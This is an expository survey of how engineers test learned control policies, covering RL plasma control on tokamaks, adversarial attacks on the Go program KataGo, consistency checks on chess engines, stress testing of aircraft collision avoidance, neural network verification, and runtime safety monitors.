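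For seven discharges, the team compared the last 100 milliseconds under the usual PID controller with the first 100 under the policy. The average error was typically 1 to 5 mm for both. The policy used less coil voltage in all seven, which would happen by chance once in 128 times if each controller were equally likely to use less. However, the PID controller always ran first, so the plasma could have become easier to control by the time the policy took over. Running the policy first in half the discharges would test this.

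These results support a claim of similar accuracy with less effort, but they do not show that the policy would reduce the machine's high disruption rate. In one discharge, the policy stayed in control while operators lowered the plasma's current, and the plasma then drifted and oscillated more. The policy had not changed, but the plasma now responded differently to the coils.

The team also added an integral term to correct for errors in the simulator's model of the plasma. In a simulated test, the term reduced the policy's error by 78%, from about twice that of PID control to less than half. This error measure gives more weight to later errors. The coil voltage rose by about a quarter but was still below PID's.

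The simulator behind these results needed some correction. To match two real discharges, the team multiplied the simulated position signal by 2.6 in one case and 2.3 in the other, and added noise. Without these changes, the simulated plasma in the second case tended to make large movements or escape control, although the real one had not. A good match after such adjustments is weaker evidence that the simulator will match a new discharge than a match predicted in advance.

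### Live control or offline design

A learned policy can be useful without controlling the coils. In *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning before the discharge to plan how to lower the plasma's current and heating at the end. They then entered the plan into TCV's conventional control system by hand. They argue that this approach is easier to apply to future safety-critical machines than live control by a learned policy. People can examine a plan before using it, and the network does not have to respond correctly within microseconds.

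This final phase, the *rampdown*, is a good test because it pushes the plasma towards several instabilities. The team trained a model on 311 earlier TCV rampdowns, only five of them near the target high-performance conditions. With the original plan, the plasma disrupted at a current of about 80 kA. After some early failures, five high-performance discharges in a row ended safely at low current and energy. The team also raised the starting current by 20%, to a level with no earlier rampdown data, and both attempts succeeded. Wang and colleagues urge caution about the statistics because the whole experiment had only nine discharges, and the team used two of those to fix a software fault.

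Offline planning does not remove the simulation gap. In one early failure, the distance between the plasma and the inner wall differed slightly from the plan. This made the vertical instability grow about ten times faster, and the plasma disrupted. The team then included random errors in this distance during training. In a later discharge, similar errors had almost no effect on stability.

A fixed plan also cannot respond to surprises. In one of the higher-current discharges, a heating beam failed, and the plasma happened to survive. Wang and colleagues suggest that future systems may need to adjust the plan during the discharge or choose from a library of plans. Either way, a controller must correct the plasma's height thousands of times a second, which no plan made in advance can do, so the choice is how much of the live control to leave to conventional controllers. The learned plans were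 also fairly simple, and the team thinks a human expert with the same fast simulator might have found similar ones, so the results may owe more to the simulator than to the reinforcement learning.

Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, also propose using their policy offline, to plan the start of a discharge on the Chinese tokamak EAST. In 1,024 simulated tests, the policy formed the required type of plasma in 86% of cases and held it to the end in 58%, a share that fell to 28% for the highest target currents. They say the policy is accurate enough for planning but not for live control, where a conventional controller can do better.

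One of Wang's co-authors works at Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the company behind the SPARC tokamak. But the preference for offline design is the researchers' own, not a rule set by the teams running SPARC or ITER, the international reactor project in France. Past experiments are a more direct guide to what operators will allow. At DIII-D, the shape policies took over late in discharges so they would not disturb other research, and a conventional fast controller for the plasma's height stayed on during the first test. The policy for avoiding tearing could request only a heating power and a shape, which the conventional system turned into commands for individual beams and coils. EXL-50U returned to its usual controller after a fraction of a second.

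Larger machines will probably need stricter conditions. Seo and colleagues warn that even a few disruptions could permanently damage ITER's inner surfaces. Degrave and colleagues acknowledge that their policies are not guaranteed to avoid disruptions, and say a machine that cannot tolerate disruptions needs a simpler fallback controller or an automatic interlock. Subbotin and colleagues propose treating any plasma outside the conditions covered in training as a failure and activating the machine's protection. Superconducting coils also respond more slowly than TCV's copper ones, a concern the physicist Ghim Young-chul raised with Physics World. A policy trained with TCV's delays could not simply be transferred to a machine with superconducting coils.

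### Recognising a simulation gap

The pattern of errors on the machine often suggests what the simulator left out.

| What testers see | Example | Remedy | Evidence for the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A steady offset from the target | Plasma current on TCV | Give the policy the average or accumulated error | Smaller offsets in simulation |
| A gain in simulation that disappears on the machine | Stricter reward on TCV | Check whether real conditions fall near the edge of the training range, then widen it | The cause is still a hypothesis |
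| Errors that grow with heating | First shape policies on DIII-D | Vary the plasma's pressure more realistically in training | Later policies worked on DIII-D |
| Worse control in a new phase | Falling current on EXL-50U | Design for a wider range of plasma responses, or update the model as the plasma changes | Proposed for future work |
| Commands that reach a limit and stop there | Minimum heating on DIII-D | Include the limit in training | Follows from the failure, but untested |
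| A small error in position that causes a large loss of stability | Rampdown on TCV | Add such errors to training | A later discharge withstood them |
| Equipment that sticks or behaves irregularly | Coil power supplies on TCV | Penalise the conditions that cause it | Worked on TCV |

A mismatch in the sensor signals can look like a fault in the policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026) describes a policy for controlling how fast different parts of the plasma rotate. On a real tokamak, the rotation followed the targets but with steady errors. The simulation and the experiment had used different programs to estimate the rotation, a difference that strongly affected the policy's commands. *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control* (2026) addresses such mismatches by converting the cleaner signals reconstructed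 after a discharge into the noisier kind available during it, and training the policy on the converted signals.

Testing a policy in a second simulator can catch some problems before anyone uses the machine, because a policy that depends on the quirks of one simulator will probably do worse in another. *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026) trained a policy for DIII-D in one simulator and compared it with the standard controller in an independent one before testing it on the tokamak. The comparison would still miss any error that the two simulators share.

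For a machine that has run few or no discharges, simulators other than the one used in training may be the only test available. Choi, Nam and Seo (2026), in *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, trained a policy to control the stored energy and a measure of the magnetic stability of a simulated plasma the size of ITER's. The typical error was 3.2% with the physics model used in training, and 5.3% and 4.3% with two others. For real machines, they suggest starting at operating points where the heating and other controls can be adjusted in both directions, then working towards the limits.

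In another test, the policy received a faulty measurement. The target for the stored energy was 270 megajoules, and partway through the run 50 megajoules were added to the reading. The policy reduced the heating until the reading was back near 270, as a good feedback controller should. This left the true energy at about 223 megajoules, 17% below the target. A tester watching the same sensor as the policy would have seen almost no error, so detecting this kind of fault requires an independent measurement.

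## Searching for situations in which a superhuman player fails

The plasma teams could test a policy against a known limit or a faulty sensor because someone had already thought of those problems. Testers have to search for the failures that nobody has thought of. Tests on Go and chess programs show how well such searches work. These programs outplay every human, so general weakness cannot explain their failures.

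### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. Like AlphaGo Zero, it learned by self-play and searches ahead before it moves. Programmers measure the amount of search in *visits* per move. Without search, KataGo plays about as well as a top-100 European player, and with 4,096 visits it is much stronger than any human.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program with the sole aim of beating KataGo. Such an opponent, trained to find situations in which a particular policy fails, is called an *adversarial policy*. The training worked like this:

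1. The attacker starts with a random network and plays against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learns only from its own moves, because the aim is to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
2. When the attacker looks ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It can submit any position to that network but cannot see the numbers inside it.
3. A random player would lose every game against full-strength KataGo, so training begins with an early, weak version. The attacker moves on to later versions as it improves, and then to versions that search more.

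The first attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The team then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Repeating the training against the patched program produced a different attacker, which used about 14% as much computing as KataGo had. It also beat KataGo without the patch:

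| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but at 10 million visits a single move takes over an hour on a high-end home computer. The attacker played only 50 games at that setting, so its true win rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, and even at the low end KataGo would lose more often than it wins.

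In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, although a human player would see the danger much earlier.

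The attacker beats KataGo, but it plays Go so badly that even amateurs beat it. KataGo beats amateurs, so no single rating of strength can describe all three. The attacker's losses to amateurs also show that it is not simply a better Go program than KataGo.

One of the researchers, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, studied the attacker's games and learned to use its method without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, a head start that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. People have since used the method against several other leading programs. The attacker itself, which had trained only against KataGo, won only 6.1% of its games against one of these programs, Leela Zero.

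### Why the defences have not held

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a ring was already forming. Soon afterward, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a KataGo network using only 32 visits. But after further training against the new networks, the attacker won 47% of 400 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

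Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. They trained new attackers against each one:

| Defence | Search per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 visits | 81% |
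| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 visits | 78% |

The practice positions made KataGo harder to beat. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the first attacker won 27% of games when the December 2023 network used 65,536 visits. However, another attacker found a weakness that didn't involve rings. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing. This "gift attack" won 91% of games at 512 visits, several times the search that the network needed for superhuman play.

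In the nine-round defence, the team repeatedly trained KataGo to beat the latest attacker, then trained the attacker to win again. KataGo learned to beat each attacker it had met, usually in more than 95% of games, but each new attacker found a ring of a slightly different size or shape. A human would find these variations no harder to defend against, so KataGo had apparently learned to recognise particular rings rather than the general idea.

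The last defence tested an explanation for the weakness. KataGo's developer had suggested that its type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, learns a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a *vision transformer*, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached roughly the level of top human players but still lost to ring attacks, so the type of network is at most part of the cause. They now suspect self-play, since a program that plays only against itself may never explore such positions. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, much as the racing drones did in league play.

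Defending against a known attack takes relatively little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them. But the defender needs examples of many attacks in advance, because an attacker can succeed with any one that still works.

By 2026, KataGo was further ahead of humans in ordinary play, but professionals still thought Go programs could be tricked. In July, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, and 凤凰网 reports that few in the Go world had expected him to win. The handicap was worth about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), and KataGo had only 20 seconds a move. Shin won by avoiding fights and protecting his lead, so the match did not test the ring weakness.

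A month later, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said in a live stream that people could beat the best programs by "playing dumb", even after giving the programs a nine-stone handicap. 凤凰网 quotes him as saying that researchers first found the trick using very weak programs and that humans then copied it, which matches the history of the ring attack. He didn't give a win rate or name a current version, so his remark is weak evidence about any particular program. He also said he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known the trick when they played, but nobody has tested this.

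### Looking for contradictions

A failure in Go is easy to confirm because the program loses the game. It is harder to show that a superhuman program has misjudged a single position, since no human knows the right answer. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) avoid this problem by asking the program two questions that must have the same answer. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong.

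Consider a simple chess position and its mirror image, in which the players swap colours and the board flips from top to bottom:

| | Original | Mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Player to move | White | Black |
| That player's pieces | King g1, queen d1, pawn e4 | King g8, queen d8, pawn e5 |
| Opponent's pieces | King h8, rook a8 | King h1, rook a1 |

The player to move has exactly the same prospects in both. Suppose a program scores positions from −1 (a certain loss for that player) to 1 (a certain win), and gives the original 0.7 and the mirror image 0.1. Whatever the true value v is,

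|0.7 − v| + |0.1 − v| ≥ 0.6,

so at least one score is wrong by 0.3 or more. The tester does not need to know which one, or how to play chess well.

The symmetry must be exact. Reflecting the board from left to right, for example, puts the kings on squares from which they cannot castle. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) used this reflection to test language models, and in 349 of its 500 pairs the original position still allowed castling. A small difference between the scores in those pairs might therefore be correct.

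Fluri and colleagues applied four checks to Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program, with 400 steps of search per position. They compared Leela's scores before and after swapping colours, making a player's only legal move, or making the move Leela recommended. They also compared scores before and after rotating or reflecting boards without pawns or castling. The table shows how often the two scores differed by more than a given amount.

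| Check | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped colours | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| Only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |

Large contradictions are rare, but 0.03% of 400,000 positions is still about 120. In one, from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After the move, Leela's estimate fell to zero, because the move let White force checkmate.

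Eight times as much search reduced the contradictions over recommended moves only by a factor of three to about seven. Playing strength is also an unreliable guide to consistency. Fluri and colleagues set up two versions of the chess program Stockfish to play about equally well. Swapping colours changed the score by more than 0.25 in 4.7% of positions for the version with a neural network and in 1.4% for the version with older handwritten rules. The older version had to search many more positions to play as well, which may be why it was more consistent.

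Random sampling is inefficient for finding rare contradictions, so the team also used a *genetic algorithm*, which keeps the positions with the largest contradictions, combines and alters them, and repeats. With Leela at 1,600 steps of search, random sampling found differences above 0.5 in 0.05% of rotated or reflected boards. The genetic algorithm found them in 0.2% to 0.5%, although it tested only one of the seven rotations and reflections.

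Some chess models generate moves as text and can make illegal ones. An illegal move is an error however well the model usually plays, so looking for illegal moves is another test that needs no expert. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), an adversary plays legal moves chosen to make an illegal reply as likely as possible.

### Finding the likeliest accident

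Most machines have no opponent trying to defeat them, so a tester may care less about the worst possible situation than about the most likely one that ends badly. *Adaptive stress testing* searches a simulator for that situation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. ACAS X has since become the standard replacing an older system, TCAS.

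The search controls everything in the simulator that happens by chance, which in these tests was how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the chance events at each step, the aim is to maximise

p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(xₙ)

among the paths that end in a near mid-air collision, meaning that two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Suppose one such path needs a single manoeuvre with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and another needs three milder ones with a probability of 1 in 10 each. The second path has a probability of 1 in 1,000, so it is the more important one to find.

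Lee and colleagues turned this into a reinforcement learning problem. At every step the search program receives a reward of log p(x), because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities. At the end it receives a bonus for a near collision, or a penalty equal to the distance by which the aircraft missed each other. The penalty guides the search toward near collisions. The team had only a compiled version of ACAS X and could not see its workings, so the search chose the starting values for the simulator's random numbers and replayed the promising sequences.

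The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. The team started from encounters that were likely to bring the aircraft close together, so these figures are not accident rates. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, ordinary random simulation found no near collisions in the same computing time as the search.

In several two-aircraft cases, the planes crossed in altitude during the five seconds it took a pilot to respond, so the aircraft told to climb was by then the lower one and climbed towards the other. In some three-aircraft cases, all three received conflicting messages and the same instruction, so they gained no vertical separation. This problem comes from coordinating the aircraft in pairs. The ACAS X developers already knew of it and were working on it.

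The same search can compare a new system with its baseline. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and rewarded the search for finding near collisions that happened with only one of them. From 2,700 starting encounters, they found 28 paths (from 10 encounters) on which only ACAS X failed and 39 (from 22 encounters) on which only TCAS failed. ACAS X was safer overall, but it sometimes gave its warning later than TCAS, and average accident rates would not have shown the cases where this mattered.

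*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) reports that researchers have since extended the method to self-driving cars, flight management systems and language models.

### What it means to find nothing

| Method | What the tester needs | What finding nothing leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial policy | A copy of the policy to play against and query, and plenty of computing | A different attacker, or a longer search, may succeed |
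| Consistency check | The policy's answers, and a rule that two answers must obey | The answers may agree and both be wrong |
| Adaptive stress testing | A simulator with controllable chance events, their probabilities and a definition of failure | The search may have missed a path, or the simulator may lack the cause |

An unsuccessful attack can make a defence look stronger than it is, as happened with the nine-round KataGo defence. One attacker stalled at a 4% win rate when KataGo used 4,096 visits. A tester who tried only that attacker might have called the defence a success. Another attacker, trained from a different starting point, won 42% of games even though KataGo used 16 times as much search.

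Consistency checks can also miss a useless program. One that called every chess position a draw would pass all four. Random checks can still support a claim about how often failures occur, as the drones' crash-free flights did. None of the 400,000 colour swaps changed Leela's score by more than 0.75. If the positions were independent, the true rate of such changes in similar positions would be below about 1 in 130,000, with 95% confidence. A directed search gives no such bound, because it does not sample situations in proportion to how often they occur in use.

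Adaptive stress testing found no near collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters. Lee and colleagues say they cannot tell whether no near collision was possible or the search missed one. The simulated sensors also had no noise, so the search could not have found a failure caused by a noisy sensor. Ruling out failures altogether requires a mathematical proof, which engineers have attempted for neural networks that do the same job as ACAS X.

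A search that needs less computation can try more possibilities. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that looks for situations that defeat a policy without first training an attacker. It can be used on different types of policy, whereas the Go attack uses a computationally intensive search built around the victim's network.

### Whether the failures are too contrived to matter

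No sensible Go player would build the positions that defeat KataGo, and people used the program for years without noticing the weakness. Its owners could reasonably say it is still an excellent training partner. Wang and colleagues also accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

This defence holds only if nobody wants the policy to fail. An opponent who gains something by winning is more likely to create strange positions because they work. The ring attack took a lot of computing to discover, but Pelrine could then repeat it by hand, including against programs that the attacker had never trained on. Such a weakness would matter much more in a policy that flies a fighter aircraft than in one that serves as a training partner.

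The objection is stronger when there is no opponent. Leela's highest rate of contradictions came from randomly generated boards without pawns, which masters rarely encounter, so that rate is weak evidence about Leela's ordinary games. The recommended-move check is better evidence because its positions came from real games.

Adaptive stress testing addresses the objection by looking for likely failures, but which failures count as likely depends on the probabilities in the simulator, which may be inaccurate. In some of the near collisions, one pilot suddenly climbed or dived towards the other aircraft. Lee and colleagues think this is even rarer than their model implies, because real pilots receive an earlier traffic alert that the simulator left out. People who know the operation therefore still have to decide which failures are worth fixing. ACAS X could guard against sudden manoeuvres by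 warning pilots sooner, but it would then interrupt many more flights that were in no danger.

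## Setting limits that hold whatever the policy does

A search for failures may miss one, so engineers who need a firmer guarantee can set a limit, such as a minimum distance from other aircraft, and make sure the policy cannot break it. They can do this in two ways without understanding how the policy makes its choices. *Formal verification* proves mathematically, before anyone uses the policy, that it meets a written requirement for every input in a stated range. *Run-time assurance* uses a separate monitor to watch the policy as it runs and override it before it breaks a limit.

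### Passing bounds through a network

Tests cannot cover every input, because a sensor reading can take any value in a continuous range. A *verifier*, the program that looks for a proof, works with whole ranges instead. It starts with the range of each input and calculates the possible range of each later quantity, through to the output.

Consider a tiny network with two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and the output

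y = max(0, 2a − b) − max(0, a + b).

Each max(0, x) is a *ReLU*, a common building block of neural networks that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose y must stay between −1.5 and 1.5. The simplest method, *interval bounds*, takes three steps:

1. The lowest value of 2a − b is −1 and the highest is 2, so the first ReLU gives between 0 and 2.
2. The lowest value of a + b is 0 and the highest is 2, so the second ReLU also gives between 0 and 2.
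3. The output y is therefore between 0 − 2 = −2 and 2 − 0 = 2.

These bounds are correct but too wide. For y to reach 2, a would have to be 1 in the first term and 0 in the second. The true range is −1.5 to 1, so the network meets the requirement, but the verifier has not proved it.

Splitting the inputs into two groups completes the proof. When a is at most 0.5, the same three steps give 0 to 1 for the first ReLU and 0 to 1.5 for the second, so y is between −1.5 and 1. When a is at least 0.5, neither 2a − b nor a + b can be negative, so both ReLUs return their inputs unchanged. Then y = a − 2b, which is also between −1.5 and 1.

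This combination of splitting and bounding is called *branch and bound*, and the best verifiers use it. The number of splits can be enormous, because each ReLU either passes on its input or gives zero, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method can avoid very long running times in the worst cases. In practice, their verifier often had to split only about 10% of the ReLUs before the bounds determined which case applied to each of the others.

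### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Its advice came from a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was worryingly large for certified aircraft computers, so researchers had trained 45 small networks to replace it. Together, the networks take up less than 3 megabytes. Each one uses the distance, directions and speeds of the two aircraft to score five options: "clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn to either side.

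The verifier looked for inputs that would break any of ten requirements. The table gives seven of them, and it proved the other three.

| Requirement | Networks tested | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
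| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two requirements) | 42 for each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Timed out |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was a weak left turn, the advice is the same again or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

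The last violation was a real fault. The network's advice differed from that of the table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already shown signs of this, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The other 35 violations turned out to be acceptable, so the requirement was wrong in those cases. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so one that has just advised a turn may do so again even when the other aircraft is far away.

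Proofs also get harder as the range of inputs grows. Katz and colleagues checked whether small changes to one set of inputs could alter a network's advice. Ruling this out took six seconds for changes of up to 0.01 in each input, but four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

### What verifiers can prove in 2026

Verifiers can now check these networks easily. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 combinations of ACAS Xu network and requirement within the 116-second limit for each. The requirement holds in 139 combinations and is violated in 47, and at least 35 of the violations concern the faulty requirement. One of the tools, PyRAT, took less than three seconds on each of the first 45 combinations, which appear to test the first requirement in the table above. Proofs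 of that requirement took 2.7 hours on average in 2017. Faster hardware explains part of the difference.

Larger networks give mixed results. The table shows how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, did on some of the tasks.

| Task | Parameters in each network | Cases | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft by camera | 203,000 | 60 | 100% |
| Recognising objects with the VGG16 network | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
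| Recognising objects with small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 62% |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 80%, all of them violations |

The number of parameters is evidently a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The proofs for VGG16 cover only small changes to the pixels of particular images, so they don't show that the network recognises objects reliably. The vision transformers are thousands of times smaller but contain more complicated operations.

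Policies that use cameras raise another problem, because a requirement has to refer to the numbers the network receives. Nobody can specify, pixel by pixel, every image in which an aircraft is a metre left of the centre line. One workaround, used for the taxiing task, is to attach an image generator to the controller, so that the combined network's inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that vary the surroundings. A proof about the combined network covers only images the generator can produce, and a real camera may produce others.

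A verifier is software, so it can also be wrong. The competition's organisers include puzzles with known answers and networks with hidden violations, and they give 10 points for a right answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one. In the main part of the competition, NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while α,β-CROWN gave one. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second and gave no such answers.

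The scoring cannot catch every false proof. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer cases, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. ACT received full marks because no other tool found a counterexample. But the task's designers had removed the cases with easily found counterexamples, and ACT gave ten faulty answers elsewhere, so its perfect score is weak evidence that the proofs are valid. An engineer relying on such a proof should confirm it with a second verifier. A better solution, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is for each tool to produce a proof that another program can check.

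Rounding can also undermine a proof. Many verifiers treat the policy's arithmetic as exact, but the computer running the policy rounds numbers, so an output proved to be just within a limit could exceed it. Engineers can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter limit than they need.

### From one command to a whole flight

The ACAS Xu proofs cover one piece of advice at a time, but whether two aircraft stay apart depends on a long series of commands and on how the aircraft respond. *Closed-loop verification* therefore includes a model of the machine. It calculates a set containing every state the machine could be in after the first command, works out which commands the network could give next from those states, and repeats. At each step the set usually includes some states the machine can't reach, and these can build up until the result is useless.

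In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), four tools attempted 12 closed-loop problems. The controllers had at most about a thousand neurons, much smaller than many networks that verifiers can handle on their own.

One problem used VerticalCAS, a set of nine small networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend. The pilot's aircraft is descending towards another about 130 feet below it, and the two must stay more than 100 feet apart in height for ten seconds. The tools assumed that the pilot gave either a mid-range response to each instruction or the one that brought the aircraft closest together, so they did not cover every possible reaction.

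| Initial descent | Middling response | Worst response |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 feet per second | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 feet per second | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 feet per second | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 feet per second | Violated | Violated |

Each answer took less than half a second, but the limited requirement makes the results hard to interpret. The aircraft start 25 seconds away from meeting horizontally, and the test ends with 15 seconds left. A violation is therefore not a collision, since the pilot may still have time to recover, and a proof does not rule out a collision, because it covers only the period before the aircraft meet.

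The tools also had trouble with some problems that look simple. A spacecraft approaching another has to fly more slowly the closer it gets, and in simulations the learned controller stayed within this limit. No tool proved that it always does for the full range of starting speeds, but JuliaReach proved it for half that range.

The way a controller is trained can make it easier to verify, so designers who know they will need a proof can plan for it from the start. In a task where a robot drives around an obstacle, the tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained in the usual way and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of possible states instead of single states.

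Whether a controller passes verification can depend on how the machine is modeled. Three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into the required range within half a second, assuming the controller updates its command 20 times a second. The fourth tool, immrax, modeled the command as changing continuously and found a violation. Both results can be correct, but only one applies to a given machine, depending on how its controller updates the command.

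### Monitoring the policy as it runs

When a policy is too complicated to verify, engineers can leave it unproved and analyse a simpler system around it. Lui Sha and colleagues developed this approach, called the *Simplex* design, in the 1990s. It has three parts:

1. The policy controls the machine in normal operation.
2. A *fallback controller*, simple enough for engineers to analyse thoroughly, can bring the machine to safety.
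3. A monitor repeatedly checks whether the fallback could still do so if the policy kept control until the next check. If it could not, the monitor switches to the fallback immediately.

Suppose a vehicle is driving towards an obstacle at 20 m/s, and the fallback is to brake at 5 m/s². The stopping distance is

20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m.

A monitor that waits until the obstacle is 40 m away may act too late. If it checks every 0.1 seconds, the policy could accelerate at 3 m/s² between checks. The vehicle would then travel another 2.015 m and reach 20.3 m/s before braking, so the monitor has to act at

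2.015 + 20.3² / (2 × 5) = 43.2 m.

This calculation uses the most the policy could do in 0.1 seconds and makes no assumption about what it will do. The guarantee therefore holds for any policy, including one that nobody understands. However, it depends on the brakes. If they provide only 4 m/s², perhaps because the road is wet, the monitor has to act at

2.015 + 20.3² / (2 × 4) = 53.5 m.

If the designers assumed the brakes could slow the vehicle at 5 m/s² but they provide only 4, the vehicle can still hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s even though the monitor works as designed. A sensor that overestimates the distance would have a similar effect, so the monitor should have its own sensor.

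The fallback's ability also limits how much of the policy's skill anyone can use. Suppose the policy can brake at 5 m/s² on a slippery road by controlling each wheel precisely, but the simple fallback manages only 4 m/s². The monitor must act at 53.5 m, although the policy could have safely continued for another 10 m. This loss is greatest when a policy outperforms experts by operating in conditions from which only the policy can recover.

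Some machines cannot simply stop. A fallback for the Stanford helicopter would need to recover from inverted flight, and one for a tokamak would need to keep correcting the plasma's height thousands of times a second. Building a trustworthy fallback can be a large part of the work.

Engineers also need a rule for giving control back to the policy. If the policy resumes control as soon as the vehicle is just outside the danger zone, it may drive straight back in, and control will switch rapidly back and forth. Engineers usually prevent this by requiring a wider margin for returning control than for taking it away.

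### Changing a command as little as possible

Switching to full braking is abrupt. A *barrier function* allows a gentler kind of monitor, which adjusts the policy's command only as much as necessary. It is a number that is positive when the machine has room to spare and zero at the limit. For the vehicle, it can be the spare stopping distance

h = d − v² / (2b),

where d is the distance to the obstacle, v is the speed and b is the braking available. The monitor allows h to shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero:

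dh/dt ≥ −αh.

The constant α sets how quickly the policy may use up the remaining room. For the vehicle, the condition becomes a ceiling on the acceleration u:

u ≤ b × (αh / v − 1).

The table applies this at 20 m/s, with b = 5 m/s² and α = 1 per second, to a policy that always commands an acceleration of 3 m/s².

| Distance to obstacle | Spare distance | Highest permitted acceleration | Command sent |
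|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 m | 5 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 | 0 |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

At 80 m, the policy gets what it asked for. At 50 m, the monitor brakes at half strength, but it would not interfere with a policy that was already braking harder than that. When a machine has several controls, such as steering and brakes, the computer looks for the permitted command closest to the policy's:

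minimise ‖u − u_policy‖², subject to the barrier condition.

This simple version assumes that commands take effect instantly, so a real system needs an extra margin for delays. It also assumes that a permitted command always exists. At 40 m, for example, the vehicle must brake at 5 m/s², so if the brakes can provide only 4 m/s², no available command satisfies the condition.

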